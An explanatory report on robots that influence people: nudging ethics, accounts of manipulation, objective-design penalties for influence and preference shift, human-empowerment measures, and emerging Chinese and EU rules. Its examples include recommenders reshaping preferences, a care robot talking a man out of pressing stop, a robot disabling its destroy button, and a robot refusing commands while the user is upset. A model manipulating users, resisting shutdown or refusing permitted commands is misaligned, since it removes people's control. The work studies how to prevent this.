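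This objection defeats the ban on all influence, but it doesn't show that all designs influence people equally, or that designers may as well steer people however they like. Suppose a shopping robot reads out three brands of coffee. Half the customers take whichever brand it names first, and the rest split evenly between the other two. If the robot always starts with the shop's own brand, that brand gets 50% of the sales. If the robot shuffles the order, each brand averages about 33%.

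If the robot shuffles the order in which it lists the three brands, the order still sways individual customers but no longer steers them all towards the shop's brand. Showing the brands side by side on a screen might weaken the effect of order. The robot could also list the cheapest first and say so, which would let customers take the order into account. Designers can therefore compare unavoidable influences, disclose them and often reduce them.

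Any comparison needs a baseline, and people can reasonably disagree about which one to use. A spoken reminder puts more pressure on the man than a silent robot would, but less than a nurse who waits until he swallows. It is even harder to write such a comparison into a robot's objective as a mathematical penalty.

### Should a robot make people more generous?

If designers can't avoid influencing people, they might be tempted to push people towards good behaviour. The ethicist Borenstein and the roboticist Arkin, whose slides on companion robots appeared earlier, examine this idea. They imagine a robot that checks its owner's calendar and suggests she spend a free hour volunteering for an adult literacy campaign, or points out an emergency appeal. It smiles when children share their toys and looks disappointed when they don't. It taps a parent who is working when their child has been alone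 in front of the television for a long time.

Borenstein and Arkin use John Rawls's theory of justice to illustrate what "more ethical" could mean. In this theory, inequalities are just only if they benefit everyone, and the least advantaged in particular. Borenstein and Arkin recognise that nudging people to be more ethical in this sense goes beyond paternalism, because a nudge to give to charity benefits somebody else, whereas a law that makes motorcyclists wear helmets protects the rider.

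They also ask how much the user should know about the nudges. They suggest that subtle cues may sway people more than a lecture from the robot, which would mean that the most effective nudges are also the ones people are least likely to notice. As for control, they set out three options:

- Opt in: the robot nudges only in ways the user has deliberately selected.
- Opt out: the robot nudges by default until the user changes the setting.
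- No way out: the user can't turn the nudges off, and can avoid them only by not buying or using the robot.

The opt-out design works because people tend to keep whatever setting they start with. Borenstein and Arkin mention employees who never join a pension scheme that would give them free money. But for the same reason, a user who leaves the nudges on may not have agreed to them. They compare the no-way-out design to the speed limiters in some cars. That comparison is weak because a speed limiter stops a driver from endangering other people, and someone who ignores a charity appeal isn't endangering anyone in that way.

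Borenstein and Arkin don't decide whether robots should do any of this. The case against it is that neither the maker nor the owner of a robot has any right to improve its user's character. Their own example supports this, since a parent may offer a child a reward for behaving better but a stranger usually may not, and a manufacturer is much more like a stranger. A care company that owns the robot has agreed to help the man out of his chair, but that doesn't give it a say in how generous he should be.

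People also disagree about what counts as improvement. Borenstein and Arkin acknowledge that ethical theories conflict, and they list Robert Nozick among Rawls's critics. Nozick rejected the idea that justice requires redistributing wealth to fit a pattern. For a user who agrees with him, the household robot's influence would be political persuasion. It is also unclear whether the robot would improve anyone's character, since a man who donates because it looks disappointed may stop donating when it is gone.

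Borenstein and Arkin suggest that a robot's nudges could be less invasive than drugs meant to improve people morally, because the user can shut the robot off. This advantage depends on the user still being willing to shut it off, and some people in the experiments with pleading robots weren't. A no-way-out design would remove the user's control over the nudges.

The objection doesn't apply to everyone. Someone who wants to give more to charity can reasonably ask a robot for help, and parents are entitled to shape their children's character within limits. A robot may also warn a user who is about to hurt somebody, because the purpose is to protect the other person, not to reform the user. Moral nudges aimed at adults are therefore acceptable only if the user personally opts in, even if someone else paid for the robot.

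### What counts as manipulation

On one philosophical account, manipulation is influence that works because the person doesn't notice it. On another, it exploits something that weakens the person's judgement, such as loneliness or tiredness. On a third, a manipulator uses whatever works, without caring whether it gives the person a good reason to act.

Formosa combines the first two accounts when he describes robots that exploit people's biases in ways they aren't aware of. For Andriella and colleagues, a robot manipulates people if it exploits their thoughts or feelings mainly for the benefit of the system or its designers.

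Suppose a companion robot tells a lonely woman that it will look sad when she leaves, because this makes people stay longer. It then looks sad, and she stays. If manipulation has to be hidden, this isn't manipulation, because the robot told her what it would do and why. If manipulation means exploiting a weakness, it is, because the sad face takes advantage of her loneliness. The indifference account also counts it as manipulation, because a programmed expression gives her no good reason to stay.

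The verdicts reverse if the care robot puts the man's tablets beside his coffee cup without telling him why. That influence is hidden, but it makes up for his forgetfulness instead of exploiting it, and it draws his attention to something he has good reason to do.

The disagreement matters more for robots that learn. Suppose a robot rehabilitation coach tries thousands of remarks and keeps those that lead patients to exercise the most. It tells one patient, truthfully, that she is close to being able to climb her own stairs. The remark is open and gives her a good reason to continue, so it exploits no weakness. But the software would have kept a lie if the lie had worked better, so the method is wrong on the indifference account even when the remark is true. Nobody at the company needs to have intended this. Andriella and colleagues note that manipulation can be an unintended by-product of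 prolonged personalised interaction.

Designers can respond to all of these accounts without choosing between them. They can remove the sad face and tell the man about the tablets when they set up the robot. They can also check that the coach's remarks are true and relevant before the software selects among them.

### How robots can support or reduce autonomy

A robot should still be helpful even if it influences people as little as possible. Formosa argues that giving a machine more autonomy doesn't always reduce people's own autonomy. He imagines Sally, who can't move around by herself and would like a cup of tea while she reads a novel. Steering the robot to the kitchen by remote control would give her more control over it, but she would have to put the novel down. A robot that finds its own way lets her keep reading, as she wanted.

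Formosa identifies three ways social robots can support autonomy. They can help people achieve more of what they value, as Sally's robot does. They can strengthen the skills and attitudes people need to run their own lives, such as critical thinking and trust in themselves. They can also help people make choices that better reflect their values, for example by going through the pros and cons of a decision. He prefers nudges that prompt people to think, such as a warning about a likely bias, to nudges that work without people noticing.

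He also lists five ways in which robots can reduce autonomy:

- They take over decisions that matter to the person.
- They let skills fade, including the skill of making decisions.
- They distort choices through manipulation, surveillance or stereotypes.
- They make people dependent on a company, whose next software update may stop the robot working properly.
- They treat people with disrespect, for instance by using someone's depression to sell an upgrade.

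The same robot function can support one person's autonomy and diminish another's. Formosa's example is a businessman whose robot picks out his shirt and tie, which gives him time to read before a meeting. A retired tailor might consider choosing his clothes the best part of his morning. Formosa thinks that handing over a major decision, such as which school a child attends, takes away some of people's autonomy even if they opted in and the robot chooses well.

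One of his suggestions could interfere with an override. A robot that detected very strong emotion in a user's face, voice and breath could refuse a serious command until the user had calmed down. That might be sensible for an order to sell a house, but it would be dangerous for an order to stop, because people often stop machines when they are frightened.

Many of Formosa's examples are imaginary, and the evidence for the benefits is limited. A review he cites found signs that robots can reduce agitation, anxiety and loneliness in older people, but it found few high-quality studies.

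### What people say they want

The HRI Value Compass is a web tool that helps researchers in human-robot interaction (HRI) identify the values at stake in a design. *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) describes how the tool's developers reviewed the literature on healthcare, education and private homes, then checked the resulting list with two focus groups.

HRI Value Compass' *Autonomy* reports a common concern that robots might promote products or behaviour that benefit their manufacturer, especially if users don't notice. The focus groups recommended treating manipulation as a matter of autonomy, meaning freedom of thought, and treating physical independence separately. The entry also summarises a study of a companion robot for people who drink alone, in which participants were more likely to follow the robot's suggestions when it was engaging than when it acted as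 a moderating influence.

The focus groups were made up of experts in technology ethics, so they don't show what ordinary users want. The literature behind the tool reflects users' views somewhat better, since it includes studies of parents and teachers as well as Draper and Sorell's work with older people and carers.

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) concerns language models, not robots. It analyses answers that 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries gave in an existing survey. Of these people, 265 (18%) opposed AI that influences users or is biased. Only 12 wanted AI to have influence, and five had mixed or unclear views.

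The survey had no question about influence, so the 82% who didn't object to it may still mind. Respondents wrote two to five sentences on how an AI language model should behave, and 1,218 of them didn't mention influence. Of the 282 who did, 94% were against it. More people would probably have opposed it if asked directly.

However, the 18% includes both people who wanted to make their own decisions, such as one who asked the AI to "leave the decision to the human", and people who complained only about political or commercial bias, which is a different objection. The coding is also uncertain. When a second person independently coded a tenth of the answers, agreement across all the categories averaged 0.49, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

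In the same answers, people were divided about companions. Of those who mentioned whether AI should seem human, 131 wanted it to, 76 didn't, and 22 had mixed or unclear views. People also distinguished between what an AI should do by default and what it may do on request, which supports letting users opt in.

### What designers should do

A robot should tell people what it is trying to get them to do, and for whose benefit, at the moment it matters. Formosa describes a paradox in privacy policies that applies here. A short notice leaves out what people need to know, and few people can follow a complete one. A shopping robot can avoid this by saying, "The shop earns more if you choose this one."

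Users should choose the goals. Andriella and colleagues think a robot should need human approval for some proactive behaviour, such as giving unnecessary reminders or encouraging whatever it considers best for the user. They would also restrict emotional appeals unless the user, or someone with a key role in their care, has explicitly allowed them. Their example robot gives memory and thinking exercises to older adults with mild cognitive impairment. It adapts only the difficulty, reminders and encouragement, explains its recommendations, and lets users choose a different exercise.

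A user should be able to refuse a robot's suggestion with one word or gesture. The robot should then drop the suggestion, though for medicine it may give as many further reminders as the user agreed to beforehand. It shouldn't look hurt or ask for a reason.

Neither the robot's software nor the company's sales targets should reward longer use. Andriella and colleagues point out that when a system optimises for engagement, manipulation can count as success under its own performance measures. A robot rehabilitation coach might learn to avoid the hard exercises a patient needs because easy ones keep her coming back. A better measure would be how much movement she regains, even if that means she stops needing the coach.

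Children and people with dementia need stricter limits because they are often the least able to notice a robot's influence or resist it. In the Asch-style experiment, children conformed to robots but adults did not. Borenstein and Arkin report widespread agreement that nudging is generally permissible for children and people with diminished capacity, but this permission should cover only nudges that clearly benefit the person, such as encouragement to drink enough water, and never nudges to buy something or use the robot for longer.

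Formosa says that children need reminding that a robot doesn't care about them. A person with dementia may forget such a reminder within the hour, so a relative or carer should also know what the robot is trying to do and check how the person responds. If the person pushes the robot away or becomes distressed, carers should treat that as a refusal. They should also plan how to withdraw a robot before they introduce it. Andriella and colleagues cite the case of an older person in a care home who refused to sleep without Paro, a robotic seal.

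### IEEE's unfinished standard on nudging

IEEE, an engineering association that writes technical standards, has been working on rules for nudging by robots since June 2017. The project's name is P7008, and the P means the standard is still in preparation. Its original authorisation was due to expire at the end of 2021, but the project is still active. P7008 is not among the new standards in IEEE's (2026) list of board approvals from June to September.

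An earlier abstract from IEEE defined nudges as "overt or hidden suggestions or manipulations" meant to influence a user's behaviour or emotions. This definition is much broader than Thaler and Sunstein's and puts open suggestions in the same category as deception. The abstract announced a description of typical nudges and ethical ways to design systems that use them. *Nudging Robot Engineers* (2021), a poster about the project, gave the examples of a system that nudges people away from gender stereotypes in their language and robots that try to enforce mask-wearing and social distancing during the COVID pandemic. Both are closer to Borenstein and Arkin's moral nudges than to a medication reminder.

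According to the newer abstract, IEEE's *Draft Standard for Ethically Driven Nudging for Robotic, Intelligent and Autonomous Systems* would require organisations to follow set processes for designing, monitoring and evaluating systems that subtly influence behaviour. They would also have to provide documentary evidence that they had taken adequate steps to prevent harm. Monitoring is valuable because a learning robot may develop new ways of persuading people after it leaves the factory. But the abstract mentions no limit on how strongly a robot may nudge people, and no right for users to turn the nudges off.

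A second standard may be finished before the first. ISO's *Artificial intelligence — AI-enhanced nudging* describes a draft that would set guidelines and requirements for nudges that use AI, whether or not a robot delivers them. The draft has reached the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment and vote on it. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 7 September 2026 as the end of the public enquiry in Germany. IEEE has also authorised another project, P7027, on safety and trust in people's relationships with robots in homes, schools and other places where children encounter robots.

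## Can low influence be built into a robot's objective?

A robot that plans or learns picks its actions by their score, so the most direct way to limit its influence on people is to change how those actions are scored. If a person's response affects the score, a search for better plans will also find actions that change the response, even if nobody told the robot to sway people.

### How planning leads to influence

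Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, demonstrated this with automated cars. Such a car traditionally predicts where other drivers will go and keeps out of their way, which makes it timid. The researchers instead gave the car a model of how a driver would respond to anything it did, using a reward function they had inferred from human driving. As Sadigh and colleagues write it, the car chooses the plan

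$$u_R^* = \arg\max_{u_R} R_R\big(x,\, u_R,\, u_H^*(x, u_R)\big)$$

Here *x* is the situation on the road, *u_R* is the car's plan, *u_H*\* is the driver's predicted response to that plan, and *R_R* is the car's reward. The car's calculation includes the driver's response, so the car can get ahead by making her brake, just as it can by steering.

The resulting cars merged in front of drivers to slow them down, and blocked two lanes to make them move to a third. At an intersection, a car backed up slightly so that the other driver would go first. Nobody had programmed these manoeuvres as signals, and a user study suggested that they work on real people. In some cases the researchers chose the effect, such as a lane change, and the car only had to find a way to produce it. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) later had cars probe other drivers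 to learn how attentive or aggressive they were.

The formula contains only the car's reward, so it can't distinguish between backing up, which helps the other driver, and cutting in front of her, which doesn't.

Influence of this kind can also serve the person. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, built a robot that helps someone cook without knowing which of 30 recipes they have in mind. It steers towards "critical decision points", where people with different goals would do different things next. It measures how revealing a situation *s* is by adding up the differences between every pair of goals:

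$$M(s) = \sum_{i<j} D\big(\pi_i(a \mid s),\, \pi_j(a \mid s)\big)$$

*π_i* gives the probability of each next action *a* if the person has goal *i*, and *D* measures how much two such predictions differ. If the dish could be a stew or a salad, the robot fetches everything the two have in common. The person then has to put the kale in either the pan or the bowl, which shows which dish they are making.

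In simulation, a meal took 18.7 steps on average with no wasted steps. The pair needed 0.70 extra steps with this method and between 7.02 and 11.0 with the alternatives. In two trials with a real robot arm, one of the researchers played the cook. The pair needed one extra step with the method in one trial and three in the other, compared with seven to ten with the alternatives.

Most cooks would probably welcome this influence. The robot affects the order of the steps, but the cook still gets the dish they wanted without answering a string of questions. But the benefit depends on what else the robot's objective contains. In a hide-and-seek game, Ghose and colleagues used the same idea to help a robot catch the person sooner.

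### A penalty on influence

A simple remedy is to charge the robot for influencing people. Imagine a shop robot that scores 1 each time a customer picks a certain option. Customers left alone pick it half the time, but 90% pick it if the robot presses them. The designers subtract a penalty of weight *w* for any change in the proportion *p* who pick it:

$$\text{score} = p - w\,|p - 0.5|$$

Pressing scores 0.9 − 0.4*w* and staying neutral scores 0.5. The scores are equal when the weight *w* is 1, and staying neutral scores higher at any greater weight.

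The weight needed depends on the size of the reward. If the shop raises the reward to 10 per pick, pressing scores 9 − 0.4*w* and neutrality scores 5, so *w* has to exceed 10. A sales department could therefore make the penalty ineffective just by raising the reward. The form of the penalty also matters. Suppose the reward is 1 per pick, the penalty uses the square of the change, and the robot can choose how hard to press. The robot then does best when the share of customers picking the option is *p* = 0.5 + 1/(2*w*), up to the 90% maximum. A weight of 5 still leaves 60% of customers picking it, and no finite weight brings the share down to exactly 50%.

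The same penalty also applies to a useful medicine reminder. Suppose a man forgets his tablets half the time, and a spoken reminder raises the proportion he takes to 90%. If the care robot scores 1 per dose, the arithmetic is the same as for the shop robot, and any penalty weight above 1 makes it stay silent. The designers could make a dose worth more than a sale, but they would then be deciding themselves which influence is good, which they wanted to avoid by using the penalty.

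### Choosing the baseline

The designers could also change the baseline. If the man asked for reminders when the robot arrived, the baseline could be a robot that gives reminders. Reminding him then scores 0.9 with no penalty, while silence scores 0.5 − 0.4*w*.

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, showed how much can depend on this choice. Their car minimises its own cost plus a penalty for inconveniencing a human driver:

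$$C = C_{\text{self}} + \lambda \max\{0,\; C_{\text{human}} - C_{\text{baseline}}\}$$

*C*_human is the driver's cost given what the car does, *C*_baseline is her cost in some alternative situation, and *λ* sets how courteous the car is. The objective penalizes the car for making her worse off than the baseline but does not reward it for making her better off.

In simulated lane changes, a higher *λ* made the car leave a larger gap or merge behind the driver. Sun and colleagues then simulated a driver turning right as the car approached from her left. If the baseline was a road without the car, or a car devoted to helping her, she would have turned at once, so the car slowed down and let her go. If the baseline was a car that kept its speed, she would have had to wait anyway. The car then went first, because this left her no worse off than the baseline.

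Measuring influence against a baseline in which the robot carries on as before suits a car over a few seconds, but it would be a poor choice for a robot in a home. If the robot had nagged its owner for a year, more nagging would count as no influence.

### Penalising shifts in preference

The medicine reminder is wrongly penalized partly because the penalty counts changes in what the man does. He wanted to take the tablets all along. A penalty on changes in what people want would not penalize the reminder, but could still penalize a robot that reshapes its owner's tastes.

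Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, worked out such a penalty for the software that picks people's next video or article, not for robots. They represent a user's preferences at time *t* as a list of numbers *u_t* and the chosen item as a list *x_t*, and multiply the two to get the item's value to that user. The size of the shift is

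$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[\,x_t^{\top}u_t - x_t^{\top}u_t^{\text{safe}}\,\big]$$

where *u_t*^safe stands for preferences that the designers trust. *D* is large if people value what they get only because the system has changed them. A woman who would have valued an evening with her companion robot at 2, but values it at 8 after a year of its company, adds 6 to the total. The man's tablets are worth the same to him with or without a reminder, so they add nothing.

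Carroll and colleagues used two baselines for the trusted preferences. One was the user's initial preferences, and the other was how those preferences would have drifted under random recommendations. They then trained a recommender to do well by current preferences and by both baselines, with equal weight. The table gives the average value of its choices to simulated users:

| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural drift | Sum |
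|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the recommender that planned ahead pushed users towards one type of content, which they would originally have found worthless. The penalty prevented most of this but reduced engagement by about 30%. The penalised system was maximising the sum, so the large rise in that sum is less impressive than it looks. Carroll and colleagues had also set up the simulation so that the recommender could gain by changing people's preferences.

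The method has to infer preferences from choices, since nobody can observe preferences directly. When Carroll and colleagues evaluated an unpenalised recommender with a model learned from past choices, the model estimated the sum at 7.17, but the true figure was 3.36. The model still ranked the recommenders correctly, but a designer relying on its estimate would have underestimated the harm.

Inferring preferences from behaviour could also bring back the problem with the reminder. A model that doesn't account for forgetting will infer that a man who takes his tablets half the time doesn't care whether he takes them. If he then takes 90% of them after reminders, the model may record a shift in his preferences and penalise the robot for it.

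### Removing the incentive

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, avoid weighing influence against reward. They single out "delicate" parts of the world, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action, such as a person's political beliefs. The machine still pursues its goal, but its score ignores anything it gains by changing the delicate part:

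$$\text{score}(a) = U\big(a,\; Z_{\bar a}\big)$$

*U* is the ordinary score, *a* is the action the robot is considering, and *Z* is the delicate state as it would have been under a default action *ā*. If the shop robot's designers treat customers' wishes as delicate, the robot calculates its sales as if half the customers wanted the option, whatever it does, so pressing customers and staying neutral both score 0.5. The designers have no weight to tune.

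The researchers illustrated the idea with a simulated robot trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short one earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river to earn 10 points. An agent with the new objective calculates its score as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long path. If the person ends up in the river by accident, however, the agent takes the short path. The objective keeps the agent from using people as a means, but gives no weight to what happens to them.

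That gap also appeared in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. The method slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Farquhar and colleagues therefore rely on an assumption they call stability, meaning that the delicate state is unlikely to come to harm unless something has an incentive to change it. They say proving stability is an open problem.

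For the care robot, a designer could treat the man's willingness to press the stop button as delicate. The robot would calculate its score as if he were as willing to press it as he would be with a silent robot, so it would gain nothing by talking him out of it. It might still tell him that the pressure is normal, perhaps because its language model picked up soothing phrases from recordings of nurses. The assumption that his willingness is stable under such influence is doubtful if he is lonely and hears that voice every day.

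The method also requires designers to decide which parts of the man's mind belong to the delicate state. If his memory is included, the robot calculates its score as if he still forgot half his tablets, and reminders become pointless again. If only his wishes are included, reminders keep their value. The calculation also needs a simulation or further assumptions, because experiments generally can't isolate these effects over more than one step.

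### Whose preferences count when they change?

Both approaches need a version of the person to compare with. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, examined eight ways to choose one and found a flaw in each:

| Preferences that count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The ones the person has at each moment | It pays to make people easier to satisfy |
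| The ones they have at the end | Their earlier objections count for nothing |
| The ones they had at the start | The machine may hold people to views they would have outgrown |
| The ones they would have had without the machine | It can't help them improve on those, and may still influence them badly |
| Current ones, with any influence on them forbidden | Doing nothing may be the only option |
| Current ones, looking one step ahead | Clickbait still pays, and the machine is less capable |
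| One set that the designers consider correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Every set the person could come to have | A single objection can rule out any action |

Their example of the first flaw is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him one scores -100 by his standards at the time. But it also turns him into a believer, who rates each further one at +100, so converting him gives the machine a positive total over three or more steps.

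Sticking to a person's original preferences isn't safe either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to become a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A machine that kept serving his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

Shortening a machine's planning horizon rules out influence that takes many steps, but it also makes the machine ignore long-term costs. For example, clickbait can be the best choice for a recommender that considers only the next click, even when the resulting loss of trust makes it a bad choice in the long run.

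The most cautious of the eight rules lets a machine influence people only if every version of them would accept the result. For each set of preferences *θ* that the person could come to have, its behaviour *π* must be expected to do at least as well as inaction:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{inaction}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

Among the policies that pass, the machine picks one that can't be improved for one version of the person without making it worse for another. For Bob, the only policy that passes is to do nothing. A reminder would also fail if the man might one day resent it.

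Carroll and colleagues also note that the mathematics may not contain enough information to settle the matter. A stroke patient who hates her exercises at first but is later grateful for them can have the same pattern of scores as a man who misses his friends at first but comes to prefer his companion robot. Most people would judge the two cases differently, but for reasons that the formula doesn't include. The researchers are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

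### Preserving what people can achieve

Human empowerment measures what people are able to bring about, which largely avoids the question of what they want. The original measure, from 2005, is the amount of information that a person's actions can carry about what happens next. A person with four possible actions has 2 bits of empowerment if each action reliably leads to a different outcome, and none if all four lead to the same outcome.

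Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, replaced this with a measure based on goals, which they developed further in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, theirs doesn't try to learn what anyone wants. It considers a wide range of goals that a person might have and estimates *C_g*, the chance that they would achieve goal *g* if they had it, with a discount for delay. The person's power is

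$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta}$$

An exponent *ζ* above 1 favours reliable options, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. A person who can achieve any of four goals for certain has log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If each attempt succeeds only half the time, they have log₂(4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits.

This measure can distinguish the reminder from the sales pressure, though both raise uptake from 50% to 90%. Suppose half the shop's customers want the option, half don't, and all get what they want if left alone. Counting only those two goals, each customer has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. If pressure makes 90% take the option regardless of what they wanted, that falls to log₂(0.81 + 0.01), or about −0.3 bits. Without a reminder, the man takes his tablets half the time if he wants them and can always skip them if he doesn't, which gives log₂(0.25 + 1) ≈ 0.3 bits. A reminder he can ignore raises this to log₂(0.81 + 1) ≈ 0.9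 bits.

However, the robot needs an accurate model of how people would behave under each goal. If the model wrongly represents customers as able to ignore the pressure, the robot will detect no loss of power.

For several people, Heitzig and Potham combine the individual figures so that those with the least power count most:

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

*I_h* is the power of person *h*, and *ξ* sets how strongly the formula penalises inequality. With *ξ* = 1, two people with 1 bit each give *P* = −log₂(0.5 + 0.5) = 0. If the robot takes away one person's last choice between two options, that person alone adds 2⁰ = 1 to the sum, so *P* falls below zero however much power the other person gains. Large gains for two other people could still outweigh the loss, unless the designers choose a higher *ξ*. The full objective also covers future power and uncertainty, and the robot favours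 high-scoring actions but does not always choose the highest-scoring one, in case the measure leaves out something important.

Heitzig and Potham derived several predictions about how such a robot would behave:

- It offers a limited menu. People choose badly from long lists, so if a person's choices are moderately reliable (a rationality parameter of 2 in their model), the robot offers about six options.
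- It sometimes asks for confirmation. If people give the wrong order 10% of the time and delay costs 1% per step, obeying at once gives them what they want with a discounted probability of 89%. One confirmation raises this to 96%, and a second lowers it slightly because people also make mistakes when confirming.
- It commits itself in advance to responding to commands in certain ways, because people can plan better when they know what the robot will do.
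- It usually leaves its pause button working, but disables a button that would destroy it, since it couldn't help anyone afterwards.

These four results come from toy models, most of them with one simulated person and a few actions. The only test of a learning robot in the two papers is a small grid in which a locked door separates a simulated person from their goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, although it had no information about where the person wanted to go. The papers call for tests with real people and for independent attempts to break the approach.

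The robot may still disable the pause button if it expects people to press it often or to lose too much power without its help. The more useful the care robot is to the man, the stronger its reason to keep him from pausing it. The robot would therefore need an emergency stop that its planning software can't disable.

Protecting people's power doesn't guarantee low influence either. Heitzig and Potham expect, without a formal proof, that their robot might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped those people achieve more. For example, it might tell each of two neighbours that the other has already agreed to share a garden. They suggest adding a penalty for such false beliefs, but this again raises the problem of how much weight to give the penalty.

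### When helping one person disempowers another

A care robot might clear a path for the man's walking frame by pushing a cabinet in front of the back door. He can now reach every room more easily, but the neighbour who used to come in that way can't get inside or press the stop button.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied this effect in small simulated worlds where an assistant moves boxes around for a user while a bystander pursues goals of their own. They trained the assistant to increase only the user's empowerment, in the information-based sense:

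$$E = I(A;\, S_H \mid s)$$

This is the information that a person's next actions *A* carry about the situation *S_H* a few steps later, given the present situation *s*. Yang and colleagues add it up over time to get *J*, and define the bystander's loss as

$$D_B = J_B(\text{reference assistant}) - J_B(\text{trained assistant})$$

The trained assistant disempowered the bystander in 27% to 96% of the randomly generated worlds, depending on the set-up. It had no incentive to harm anyone, because its score didn't include the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues proved that the bystander loses overall if the assistant makes enough moves that help the user at the bystander's expense and any gains elsewhere are too small to compensate.

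The layout of the worlds doesn't fully explain the losses, because their rate varied widely with the assistant's objective on the same layouts. More capable assistants didn't always do more harm. The figures also depend on the baseline, which can be an assistant that moves at random. Such an assistant sometimes gets in the bystander's way too, so a comparison with no assistant at all could give different results. All the people were simulated and followed fixed rules, whereas a real neighbour might object or push the cabinet back.

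Heitzig and Potham's formula would count the neighbour's loss and give it extra weight if she had few other options. But the robot can protect only the people in its model, which may leave out someone who visits twice a year.

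## What do laws and standards require now?

No law requires robots to have objectives like the ones in these simulations. The closest are guidelines China published on 30 November 2026, which reject two objectives that could lead a robot to try to retain its users. Most other rules regulate a robot's buttons, displays, speech or paperwork rather than its objective. Some already bind manufacturers, but several of the most relevant don't apply yet.

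### China's guidelines for developers

China's Ministry of Science and Technology issued the guidelines, which an AI panel of the national science ethics committee wrote. They cover research and development, not sale or everyday use. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, developers should make sure people can intervene when necessary and have final control over what a robot decides and does. They should also build in a way to switch control to a person, who can then pause, adjust or stop the robot's operation.

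Robots that keep learning need extra supervision. Developers should check whether learning weakens human supervision, define which decisions the robot may make alone, and specify when a person must confirm. They should also reassess the risks after a major update or a move to a new setting, according to Science and Technology Daily, the ministry's newspaper. In the same article, Li Tao of Nankai University describes supervision as a practical ability to understand, judge and intervene. The care robot would not allow such supervision even with a perfect stop circuit, because its reassurances impair the man's judgement.

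Developers of robots for children, older people and people with disabilities should guard against over-reliance, emotional manipulation and improper inducement. If a robot offers emotional interaction or long-term companionship, developers should assess how attached users may become and how hard they may find it to leave, and should provide a way to end the relationship. Developers should not make longer use or stronger attachment an optimisation goal. This restriction on goals covers more than a ban on pleading would, because it also applies to tactics that nobody thought to forbid.

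The guidelines are advisory, as were the ministry's 2024 guidelines on brain-computer interfaces, which it offered to researchers for reference. But ethics committees can give the newer guidelines practical effect. China's 2023 ethics review measures, issued jointly by ten state bodies, make review compulsory for some research. Outside experts must re-examine projects on human-machine systems that strongly affect people's behaviour or emotions, and on highly autonomous decision systems where safety is at risk. A companion robot that lifts people could plausibly fall into both categories.

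### China's proposed standard for humanoids

On 2 December 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology proposed a mandatory ethics standard for humanoid robots. Xinhua reported that the ministry is taking comments from 3 to 9 December on its plan to draft the standard. The wording could therefore still change a great deal.

Under the proposal, a humanoid would have to keep reminding people that it is a robot while it is on. It would have to get the user's confirmation before intimate physical contact and have a one-touch switch to turn off its emotional mode. The standard would also limit "excessive" emotional companionship and prohibit robots from inducing emotional dependence. If the ministry adopts it, Chinese law will forbid companies from making, importing or selling humanoids that don't comply.

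Stan (2026) reports in *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* that the proposal is one of nine for humanoids. The other eight include mechanical safety and data recording. A log of what the robot said could help investigators find out why somebody didn't press the stop button, including whether the robot had influenced them. The robot makers UBTech, Unitree and Agibot are helping to draft the ethics standard. They know what is technically possible, but they also profit when people grow fond of their products.

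The one-touch switch overrides the robot's manner but doesn't control its movements. With emotional mode off, the care robot presumably couldn't tell the man that it would miss him, but it might still tell him that the pressure is normal. In Horstmann and colleagues' experiment, people hesitated longest when the businesslike robot made the plea, so a less emotional manner may not be enough.

The same ministry had published a broader framework for humanoid standards in late February 2026. According to Robotics and Automation News, its six parts range from components to safety and ethics, and cover emergency stops, limits on force, and when a robot may decide for itself and when a person must intervene. A robot that loses its connection or meets an unfamiliar situation must default to a safe state, for example by freezing or slowly lowering its arms. Freezing is reasonable for a robot on wheels,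 but a humanoid that froze in mid-stride would fall.

The framework is largely a plan for further standards, so its practical effect depends on what they contain. In August, the ministry proposed writing at least 100 key standards by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

### Stopping and supervising machines in Europe

In the European Union, most duties to make robots stoppable come from machinery law. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), binds manufacturers directly from 20 January 2027. Until then, a 2006 directive with similar rules on stopping applies.

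The Regulation's third annex requires a machine to have a control that brings it safely to a complete stop and has priority over the start controls. Once the machine has stopped, the power to the motors concerned must be cut. If the machine has to stay powered for operational reasons, it must monitor and maintain the standstill.

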